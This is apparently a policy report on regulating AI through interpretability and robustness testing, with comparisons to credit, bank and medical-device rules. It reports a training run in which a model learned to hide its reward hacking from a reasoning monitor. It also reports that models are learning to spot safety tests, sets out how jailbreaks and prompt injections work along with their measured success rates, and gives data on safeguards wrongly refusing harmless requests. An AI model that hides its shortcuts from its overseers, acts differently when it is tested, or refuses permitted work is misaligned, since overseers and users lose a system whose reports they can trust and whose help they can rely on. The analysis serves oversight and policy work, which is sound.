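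Better interpretability tools might not have solved the case, since existing ones work poorly on long sessions involving many agents. But any such tool requires a model that someone can run. OpenAI's existing monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, was not running at the time. The company said that the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been on.

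### The 2027 goal and the sceptics

Two sceptical essays appeared in May 2025, a month after Amodei set out Anthropic's goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that researchers who find no sign of deception cannot rule out that their tools missed it, and that interpretability should be one safeguard among several. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott went further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, arguing that large models may be too complex to reduce to mechanisms a person can follow. They recommended studying broader patterns of activity across the network instead.

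Nanda's objection does not depend on how fast the field improves. Even an impressive method that finds 90% of dangerous features could find nothing in a model that has one of the other 10%. Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection is a prediction about what researchers will achieve, so further research could refute it.

The largest teams have since lowered their ambitions. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had turned away from reverse-engineering whole models. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that progress on that project, including their own, had disappointed them. They now choose tasks with a measurable result, such as finding a hidden goal in a model, and try the simplest methods first. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could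 detect that it was being tested, in which a simple method worked best.

Anthropic's team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to try to fully understand how models work, and now focuses on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that researchers increasingly need to investigate real misbehaviour. Another is that models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

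Anthropic may still be pursuing the 2027 goal despite its change of priorities, since a team can detect problems without understanding the whole model. But the goal has no agreed list of problems and no required detection rate, so Anthropic and its critics could disagree about whether it had succeeded. A version that outsiders could check might require auditors to find 80% of planted flaws while raising false alarms on no more than 5% of clean models. The May 2026 rate of 12% to 15% is far below 80%, although the auditors had a hard version of the task. Meeting this standard by the end of 2027 would take a very large improvement in about a year.

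Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that superposition was largely a misreading of the evidence. In InceptionV1, an old image model, almost no neuron in the last layer made sense to researchers. After ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of them did. Cammarata believes people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will respond.

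Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. He and Tigges work for Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. Goodfire has discussed an acquisition or partnership with OpenAI, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Even if the hypothesis is right, researchers could understand most neurons without finding most problems. One neuron in the study by Tigges and colleagues concerns Colorado but has a rare second role involving tornadoes. A dangerous behaviour could also depend on a neuron's rare role, and an auditor who had looked only at typical examples would miss it.

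### What interpretability costs

Researchers can either study an ordinary model through a simplified copy or build a model to be interpretable from the start. Only the second approach reduces the performance of the model the company uses, because with a copy the company can keep running the original. The quality of the copy still matters, because researchers cannot see whatever it leaves out.

Early sparse autoencoders left out a lot when they reconstructed a language model's activations. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when researchers replaced the activations at one layer with such a reconstruction, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Replacing the activations at several layers, as the study of circuits requires, could make its predictions even worse.

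Later results look better. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that when Goodfire's researchers switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a model, its loss (its average error in predicting the next token) rose by only 2.9%. Most of the network's activity at any moment may therefore be irrelevant to its output, which would leave researchers much less to explain. The two figures are not directly comparable, though. Bushnaq points out that when a model is already good, a small rise in loss can hide a large drop in ability. It is also unknown whether Goodfire's result holds for the leading companies' models, because their designs are secret.

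OpenAI tried the second approach in November 2025. Its researchers trained small language models with most of the connections between neurons forced to zero, so that each neuron interacted with only a few others. The circuits became simple enough for a person to follow. But these models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. At 100 times, a training run that normally costs $1 million would cost $100 million. This evidence suggests that a law requiring large language models to be inherently interpretable would keep the most capable ones off the market, though Rudin's rule would exempt them.

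Reading an ordinary model's activations can take a lot of computation too. An NLA generates hundreds of tokens for each activation it describes. If it generates 300, describing one activation for each token of a 1,000-token conversation takes 300,000 tokens. Anthropic considers this impractical for whole transcripts or for large-scale monitoring during training. A company could use an NLA on samples and in investigations after something has gone wrong.

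### A demand that spoils its own measure

The easiest way to monitor a large model is to read the reasoning it writes before it answers, so a legislator might want to require companies to reduce the amount of bad reasoning. Google accidentally tested something close to this approach.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describe the company's safety work on its Gemini 4 Argon model. Part of this work concerned reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns credit in training without properly doing the task. For example, a coding model might alter the tests so that its broken program passes. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

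*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the report's results. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model only by the words in its reasoning would have thought the penalty was working.

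| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks, if they rose in line with the signs of hacking | 100 | 126 |
| Hacks the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks the model did not mention | 11 | 46 |

On that assumption, a monitor reading the reasoning would have recorded a 10% improvement while hacking got 26% worse and silent hacking quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate, so the penalty is the likely cause. But a single small run cannot show how large the effect would be in a leading model.

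A legal limit on suspicious reasoning would give every company a reason to do deliberately what Google did by mistake, because training a model not to mention shortcuts may be easier than training it not to take them. Similarly, if a company had to pass an interpretability scan of a model's activations and used the results in training, the model might learn to avoid the patterns the scan detects but keep the behaviour behind them.

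One solution is to require companies to report whether any training penalised a model's reasoning or activations, and to keep at least one detection method out of training. An inspector could check both against the company's training records. The inspector should also measure the behaviour directly where possible, as Google did by examining the solutions.

### What a regulator could check today

| Requirement on the company | Could a regulator check it now? |
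|---|---|
| Report which interpretability methods it used on each model, what they found and what it changed as a result | Yes, by comparing the report with internal records |
| Let outside researchers examine activations | Yes, because the researchers would know whether the access worked |
| Keep a runnable copy of any model involved in a serious incident | Yes, by running it |
| Let independent auditors search its models for planted flaws | Yes, by counting the flaws they find and their false alarms |
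| Reach a fixed detection rate before release | Only for the planted flaws, which may be unlike the real ones |
| Show that a model has no hidden dangerous tendency | No, because a clean scan may have missed it |
| Explain fully how the model works | No |

Published accounts of the 2026 audits leave open whether a finding ever changes a release. A reporting rule would answer this by requiring a company to record the decision it planned before the interpretability work, the finding, and the decision it made afterwards. If the two decisions were the same for every model over several years, a regulator could reasonably ask what the work was for. Such a rule is close to what Amodei wanted from governments in 2025.

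Giving outside researchers access to a model is harder than checking that they have it. A model's activations and training data are commercial secrets, and copying its parameters amounts to stealing it. Researchers could work on the company's premises, as METR's did, with the right to run the model and record its activations. However, few people are available to do this work. *Reverse engineering*, part of a review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work full time on reverse-engineering models, and AI companies employ some of them.

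A regulator could at first run detection exercises without a pass mark. It might ask each company to supply ten copies of a model, have an independent group plant flaws in six of them, and publish how many of the six the auditors found and how many of the other four they wrongly flagged. The group would need to invent new flaws each year, because companies would otherwise build tools to find last year's. After a few rounds, the regulator would know what detection rate is achievable and whether auditors with interpretability tools do better than auditors who only question the model.

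The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful techniques could get worse as AI develops. This is a reason to start regular exercises soon, since they would show any decline.

Customers have less power here, since a company that sells access to a model over the internet does not normally let buyers see the model's activations. A large buyer could ask for the same reports as a regulator, or for the results of an independent audit. It could also choose a model whose parameters anyone can download. Anthropic has released NLAs for several such models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) released the code for a tool that needs less compute and lists the concepts a model represents at each layer, with a demonstration on an open model. A bank that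 used an open model could hire auditors to examine it without the developer's permission.

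## Tests of whether AI systems withstand attack and changed conditions

A regulator or customer can test robustness without looking inside a model, by changing the inputs or attacking the system and counting the failures. They can use the count to compare products, but its meaning depends on what they tried and how many times.

### How testers measure robustness

Testing on shifted data shows how a system performs in conditions unlike those in its training. The mortgage models built on 2006 loans failed such a test in 2007. Language models are trained on so much public text that testers have to write new tasks and keep them private. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this for GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters). According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model solved 75% of a public set of software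 problems, close to the 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private test, which involved rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A buyer who saw only the public results would have thought the models nearly equal. The two tests cover different skills, though, so unfamiliarity may explain only part of the wider gap on the private one.

Testers usually measure resistance to deliberate attacks by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the system do what the attacker wants. For language models, the two most important kinds of attack are jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak gets a model to answer a request that its maker trained it to refuse. A prompt injection hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. Customers have more reason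 to demand protection against prompt injections, which usually harm them, than against jailbreaks, which mostly endanger other people.

A success rate covers only the attacks on the tester's list. Testers can also let experts try any attack they like and measure how long it takes them to find a failure. This is closer to what a determined attacker would do, though the result depends on who the experts are.

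A mathematical guarantee covers every input within a defined range. Suppose an applicant falls 12 points short under the simple credit model, which adds 2 points for each £1,000 of income and subtracts 3 for each £1,000 of debt. If applicants can overstate their income by at most £2,000 and hide at most £2,000 of debt, a forged application gains at most 4 + 6 = 10 points, so no forgery within those limits gets this applicant a loan. The guarantee does not cover hiding £4,000 of debt, which would gain the missing 12 points.

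Software can calculate similar limits for a neural network, but they tend to become too loose to be useful as the network grows. The problem is more basic for chatbots, because people can phrase a request in endless ways and nobody has defined a range of wordings that would include the ones attackers choose. The kind of proof Russell wants is therefore possible for a small credit model but not for a chatbot.

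### Why a low failure rate can be too high

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an AI system's safeguards fail against 0.1% of attacks and an attacker makes 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. To reduce that chance to 1%, the company would have to cut the failure rate per attempt to about 1 in 100,000. Attackers can automate their attempts, so making 1,000 of them may cost very little.

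Real attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reports that a single prompt injection attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a computer through its screen. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have had an 86% chance of success within ten. The measured figure was only 78.6% after 200, probably because some of the test scenarios resisted nearly everything. The formula for independent attempts therefore overestimates the chance of success against a mixed set of targets. It can also underestimate the damage, because an attack that works on one firm may work on every firm that uses the same model.

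With Anthropic's safeguards switched on, the attack's success rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same attack failed all 200 times even without safeguards. A success rate is hard to interpret unless the tester also states the number of attempts, the setting and the safeguards in use.

### Recent results

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 advanced systems. In December 2025, the institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its experts had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of malicious request, for every system they had tested. But the jailbreaks were taking longer to find. For requests about biological misuse, the experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one leading system and more than 7 hours to jailbreak another released six months later.

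The improvement was uneven. Simple, widely known jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and a system with strong defences on biology could be weak on other subjects. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Scores on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in attack success. The AI Security Institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources a company puts into them.

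That is encouraging for anyone who wants to demand robustness, because companies with weak defences could do better with methods that already exist. It does not show how much a given improvement would cost. To estimate Tsoy's β, researchers would also need to know what each company had spent.

Other sources also report improvement. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* found that prompt injections were succeeding less often over time, though Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* put the success rate at about 50% when attackers get ten attempts. The full review, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), followed in February 2026 and drew on more than 100 experts. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, it concludes that safeguards are improving but people can still get round them, especially on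 open-weight models.

Later results are much better for some products. Gray Swan, a security company, maintains a prompt-injection benchmark that it built with the British and American government institutes and several AI developers. It contains 1,804 attacks from public competitions, spread over 37 scenarios. Anthropic published results in September 2026:

| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 |
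|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from any other company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. A limit of 10% would therefore have clearly separated the products. Anthropic had an interest in publishing this comparison, but Gray Swan ran the tests and left the Claude models' special protections against prompt injection switched off. The other companies' models may have had such protections on.

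OpenAI has also made its models more resistant to attack. It trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to find weaknesses so that it could fix them before release. The Hacker News (2026) reports that one class of attack GPT-Red discovered succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and succeeds less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. These are OpenAI's own figures for an attack it knew about and could train against, so they are little evidence of how its models would withstand attacks it has not found.

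Government tests also show large differences between models from different countries. When NIST tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, the most secure one answered 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for US models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on US models to follow an attacker's instructions. The following July, GLM-5.2 did better than other Chinese open-weight models but worse than closed American ones. It refused most malicious questions about hacking but never refused on ten tasks that involved developing an attack program, so a regulator who tested only its answers to questions would have missed this weakness.

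Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, which is a further problem for any rule. A test of the published version still helps a bank that wants to know whether outsiders could hijack its own copy, but it is much less useful for judging what a criminal could do with the model.

### What safeguards cost

Making older image models robust clearly reduced their accuracy on ordinary pictures. For *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained a network to sort small photographs into ten categories. After ordinary training, it sorted 95% of them correctly, but only 4% under a strong attack. After training on attacked pictures, it sorted 46% correctly under attack, but its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell to 87%. This training also took roughly eight times as much computation, because each attack took seven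 steps to construct.

Developers of language models can avoid much of this cost by putting filters around the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that such filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests, and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that a new version added only about 1%. The company now sells one underlying model in two forms, Fable with strong safeguards and Mythos with fewer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists both at the same price, so customers don't pay extra for the filtering.

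Customers do find some of their harmless requests refused. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the company tuned Fable 5's filters conservatively to release the model quickly. When a filter blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but it affected a few kinds of user much more than others. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that one independent tester saw the older model take over on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, while another found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. A hospital laboratory might therefore get little benefit from the new model, while a law firm might never notice the filters. Fable 5.1's filters block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but still more than Opus 5's.

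The trade-off between safety and helpfulness is easiest to see when only one thing changes. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with and without the written instructions it receives in the company's own app. The instructions cut harmful answers to harmful requests from 5.3% to 0.5%, and raised wrongful refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects from zero to 0.34%. Because harmless requests are far more common, even this small increase can produce many more wrongful refusals than the number of harmful answers prevented. Suppose a service receives a million requests on sensitive subjects, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. The instructions would prevent about 50 harmful answers and cause about 3,400 wrongful refusals, or roughly 70 for every harmful answer prevented. That may be acceptable for requests about biological weapons but not for requests about mild insults.

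Models that refuse more malicious requests may also refuse more legitimate ones, but the size of this trade-off varies between models. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused more legitimate ones. In a later test, Sonnet 5 and the larger Mythos 5 each refused 90.7% of malicious coding requests. Mythos 5 helped with 99.0% of the legitimate ones and Sonnet 5 with 96.9%, so the larger model was equally strict but failed to help with only about a third as many legitimate requests. If a regulator measured only refusals of malicious requests, companies could easily pass by refusing more of everything, so any robustness standard also needs to limit wrongful refusals.

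Safeguards can also interfere with one another. In a test of prompt injection against coding agents, Fable 5.1's misuse filters redirected 95% of requests to Opus 4.8, an older model. Attacks succeeded about 10% of the time against Opus 4.8, but never in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Redirecting requests made no difference on the Gray Swan benchmark, but in some settings a filter that stops people from using a model for hacking may make a customer's agent easier to hijack. Testers therefore need to examine the whole product as customers receive it.

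### Why a pass mark ages

Gray Swan also makes an automated attacker for testing coding agents, and in 2026 it built a stronger version. Gray Swan ran both versions against the same four models on the same 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each, and Anthropic published the results. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded with protections against prompt injection switched on:

| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker |
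|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.1% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 18.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.1% | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.4% | 34.1% |

If a law had set a limit of 5%, all four models would have passed with the earlier attacker and failed with the stronger one. The ranking also changed. Fable 5.1 moved from third place to first, partly because its filters passed fewer requests to the older model. Anthropic considers the test much harsher than real life, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios used in the test and a real attacker who tried 200 times might be noticed. But a regulator who fixed both the limit and the attacks in 2025 would now be certifying products against an attacker that is no longer a threat.

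Tests also become less useful as companies learn to pass them. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) states that the company's latest models score so well on the common robustness tests that the tests can no longer tell them apart. OpenAI had already replaced its standard tests for harmful content with harder ones for the same reason. A high score may reflect real improvement or training against the particular attacks in the test, and the score alone does not show which. For example, none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, but when CAISI used software that searched for new attacks tailored to each model, the attacks succeeded sooner against GLM-5.2 than against the closed American models.

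The best way to address both problems is for an independent body to test models repeatedly, keeping its attacks private and renewing them. CAISI's hijacking test is private, and Gray Swan regularly runs new competitions and updates its benchmark from them. Gray Swan's attacks work better on the models that competitors practised on, so Anthropic leaves those models out of its comparison. A regulator would need a similar rule to avoid punishing companies that volunteer for testing.

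When testers renew the attacks, scores from different years are hard to compare unless they also run the new attacks on older products, as Gray Swan did. A company also cannot know in advance what score it will get. A regulator could set the pass mark relative to a product already on sale, for example by requiring new models to be no easier to hijack than Opus 5 under this year's attacks. Fable 5.1 would pass with the stronger attacker in the table but fail with the earlier one, and Fable 5 would fail with both, so even a relative pass mark should use several kinds of attack.

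A rule could also set the standard in hours of expert effort. For example, it might require a product to withstand 40 hours of attack by an approved team using the best methods it knows. The test would get harder as methods improved, without any change to the law. However, teams differ, which makes results hard to compare. One contractor spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards and found no universal jailbreak. That result can't be compared directly with the 7 hours it took to break the biology safeguards, because the experts, the subject and the definition of success were all different. Using two or three teams, chosen without the company's involvement, would help.

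Testing has limits even when attacks are renewed. Fattahi (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, notes that models are learning to distinguish safety tests from real use. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* adds that tests before deployment do not always predict what happens afterwards. Continued testing after release, along with reports of real incidents, would show how far a model's behaviour in use differs from its earlier test results.

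Someone also has to be in charge of testing. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report to the UK House of Commons by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in British regulation. The AI Security Institute has the expertise, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes developing good practice with companies, which might later inform formal standards, and says the institute is not seeking to impose requirements.

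### Easier to test than interpretability

A tester can record a successful attack and the company can reproduce it, whereas an interpretability finding is a claim about what a pattern inside the model means, and researchers usually have to confirm it by some other method. Testers can also score different companies' products on the same attacks, and laws, insurers and purchasing contracts can refer to those scores. Interpretability has no comparable score. The closest measure is the detection rate for planted flaws, which was at most 15% for auditors without the training data.

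Robustness tests also require less access to the model than interpretability tests do. A bank can hire testers to attack a chatbot it is thinking of buying, if the supplier's terms allow it, but it normally cannot see the model's activations. The bank can test with its own documents and tools, which matters because Opus 4.6 resisted attack almost completely in one setting but was weak in another.

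Neither kind of test can prove that a model is safe. With all its safeguards on, Fable 5.1 resisted all 1,100 attempts in a test of agents that use a web browser. If the attempts were independent, the attacks' true success rate is below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. This limit applies only to attacks like those in the test, which the testers had developed against an older model. Interpretability can help by finding signs in the activations that the model recognised the test, which would be a reason to order another test that looks more like ordinary work.

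## Existing rules in lending, medicine, aviation and frontier AI

Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, and makers of aircraft and riskier medical devices need a regulator's approval before selling them. These rules apply whether or not AI is involved. Legislators have since added laws specifically about AI, but the most ambitious, the European Union's AI Act, postpones many of its main requirements until December 2027 or later.

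### A refused loan in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate and requires them to give reasons to people they turn down. The detailed rules are in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B. Under its *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days to answer a complete application. If it refuses, it must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. It must answer such a request within 30 days. The lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low or that the application fell short of its internal standards.

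If the lender rejected this applicant for scoring too low on a scorecard, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the rule, accepts two ways of finding the reasons for the rejection. The lender can identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for those who only just passed.

| Factor | This applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
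|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 52 | 70 |
| Existing debts | 35 | 55 | 58 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 48 | 50 |
| Payment record | 55 | 50 | 62 |
| Total | 160 | 205 | 240 |

The applicant lost the most points on debts (20) and credit history (18) when compared with people who just passed, but on income (30) and debts (23) when compared with all applicants. A lender that gives one reason could therefore name either debts or income. SHAP results also depend on the comparison, and here the law lets the lender choose it. The lender must include every principal reason, but no rule fixes how many reasons count as principal. The official interpretation suggests only that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

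The letter can be very brief. It may list "income" without saying that the income was too low or how much more would have been enough. The applicant therefore has no right to be told what would have changed the decision, although that might be the most useful thing to know.

If the lender uses a neural network instead, the reasons must still "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The rule has no exemption for complex models, but it does not specify how to test whether the reasons are accurate. Because popular explanation methods often disagree, two lenders could use the same model, refuse the same person and give different reasons in good faith.

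### What the government has withdrawn

The CFPB once gave lenders more specific guidance on AI. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit even when their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders could not tick a reason on the agency's sample form if it did not accurately describe the decision.

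The agency withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. It explained in the Federal Register (2025) that it wanted to issue guidance only when necessary and when doing so would reduce compliance burdens. It was also cutting its enforcement to what the law strictly required. The circulars had interpreted an existing duty, so withdrawing them did not remove it. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026 but left the section on refusal notices unchanged, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* by NCLC, a consumer advocacy group. A lender with an opaque model therefore has the same legal duty as in 2022, with less guidance and less chance of a federal investigation.

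The April amendment made a larger change to discrimination claims. Suppose a model rejects 40% of women and 25% of men who apply, although nobody designed it to treat them differently. Under the old rule, this gap could be unlawful unless the lender had a legitimate business need that it could not meet as well with a smaller gap. Since July 2026, the rule has required proof of intentional discrimination, which is hard to find in a model that learned its patterns from data. NCLC notes that people can still bring claims about unintended gaps under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, and under some state laws. A lawsuit in Washington seeks to overturn the amendment.

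PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices. The denial letter sent to an applicant would be of little help, because it might truthfully give "employment record" as the reason even if that factor mainly separated men from women.

### What happens when the reasons are wrong

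Under the U.S. Code, an applicant who receives false or vague reasons can sue for actual losses, legal costs and punitive damages of up to $10,000. In a class action, total punitive damages are capped at $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. If a large bank sent inaccurate letters to 100,000 people, each would receive at most $5 in punitive damages. Actual losses are not capped, but an applicant would struggle to prove how much money an inadequate letter cost them. A lender that followed the CFPB's official interpretation in good faith is protected, even if a court later rejects that interpretation.

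There is some evidence of poor compliance. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes car lenders whose scoring models sometimes used more than a thousand inputs. The lenders had not checked that their method of selecting reasons produced accurate ones. Examiners told them to test it, and the lenders changed their policies and reported on their testing. The CFPB did not name the lenders or publish how many it had examined, so a compliance rate cannot be calculated from these findings.

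The same examiners learned more by working with the models themselves. At credit card companies, they found worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants and used automated tools to search for alternative models. For most of the models they reviewed, they found versions that appeared to reduce the gaps meaningfully and predict about as well. But the CFPB has since removed the standard the examiners were applying, which covered unintended gaps.

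States can also act. In the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle several allegations, including that it had given inaccurate reasons for declining applicants. According to the state, staff who declined an application by hand chose reasons from a drop-down menu that omitted some of the educational factors in Earnest's models, so they picked another reason when the real one was missing. Earnest later used a model to generate reasons automatically. When that model failed, an employee had to infer the reason without being able to see it. Earnest denied breaking the law.

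The menu would have produced false reasons even if the model had been perfectly readable. In fact, Earnest's early refinancing model was a scorecard with variables and weights that people had chosen. A regulator that wants accurate reasons therefore has to check the whole process, from the model's score to the letter the applicant receives.

Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from January 2027 Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that an AI system used to deny them a loan or a new account, and to give them a way to correct mistakes. Applicants could then see if their income was recorded wrongly, which they couldn't tell from a letter that only listed "income" as a reason.

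### Bank supervision in the United States and Canada

None of these consumer rules requires a credit model to be robust. Robustness is mainly a matter for bank supervisors. In April 2026 the three main US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on managing model risk. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) summarises the new version, which covers testing, independent validation and monitoring, including for models that banks buy from suppliers. But the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. The regulators plan to ask for public comments on how banks use them.

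The OCC, which supervises national banks, also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The advocacy group Better Markets says the OCC's approach to AI ignores the risk of unfair lending when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026).

*Guideline E-23* (2025), from Canada's banking regulator, OSFI, gives banks and insurers until 1 May 2027 to set up a system for managing all their models, including ones they buy. They must list their models and give each a risk rating. The rating determines how closely someone independent of the developers reviews the model, who may approve it and how often staff check it afterwards. Reviewers assess whether the model is explainable enough for its intended use, and monitoring must include thresholds for unacceptable performance.

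Under the guideline, how explainable a model must be depends on its purpose, its autonomy and its possible effect on customers, so a bank might demand much more of a mortgage model than of one that predicts how many people will visit a branch. The bank may also approve a model with known weaknesses if it has other safeguards or can justify using the model. OSFI's *Backgrounder* confirms that the guideline prohibits no type of model. According to the letter that accompanies OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, companies asked for more guidance on explainability and three years to prepare. OSFI added the guidance and gave them about half the time they had asked for.

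The guideline gives a refused applicant no right to an explanation. The bank decides how explainable a model must be, and its own staff judge whether the model meets that standard. This is close to what Gillis and colleagues call an evaluation obligation. The arrangement could still work well, because a supervisor can inspect the records and ask why the bank thought a black box was good enough. There will be no record of compliance before 2027.

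### Medical devices

Software that diagnoses disease or analyses medical images usually counts as a medical device in the United States, and the company needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. By mid-2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices. Almost all went through the 510(k) process, in which the company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The new product must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise new questions about safety or make it less safe or effective.

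A company that makes software to detect collapsed lungs might test it on several hundred stored X-rays and compare its answers with radiologists'. The FDA does not generally require the company to explain how the software reached each answer, so the agency's approach is closer to London's view of medicine than to Rudin's.

Explainability can change the legal status of medical software in the United States. Under the 21st Century Cures Act (2016), some software that advises doctors does not count as a medical device if the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A tool that adds points for a patient's age, symptoms and laboratory results, and shows the calculation, might qualify, while an opaque network that made the same recommendation probably would not. The exemption gives companies a reason to choose readable models without banning opaque ones, but it does not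 cover software that analyses images, where neural networks have been most useful.

The FDA sometimes clears medical devices that have not been through a clinical trial. *How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined the public summaries of 130 AI devices. For 126 of them, the companies had reported only retrospective studies, which use data that hospitals have already collected. Ninety-three had no publicly reported test at more than one site. This weakens the evidence for robustness, since a model may work less well with another hospital's scanners or patients. *Not All AI Health Tools with Regulatory Authorization Are Clinically Validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) reviewed 521 authorisations and found no published clinical validation for 43% of them.

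Companies may give the FDA evidence that they do not publish, so these figures are a better measure of what buyers can see than of what the regulator saw. But a hospital has to choose between products using the public record, which discloses little. *Evaluating Transparency in AI/ML Model Characteristics for FDA-Reviewed Medical Devices* (2025) scored the summaries of 1,012 devices on how much they disclosed about the model, its data and its performance. The average was 3.3 points out of 17. Summaries published after the FDA and its partners issued voluntary principles in 2021 scored about 0.9 points higher.

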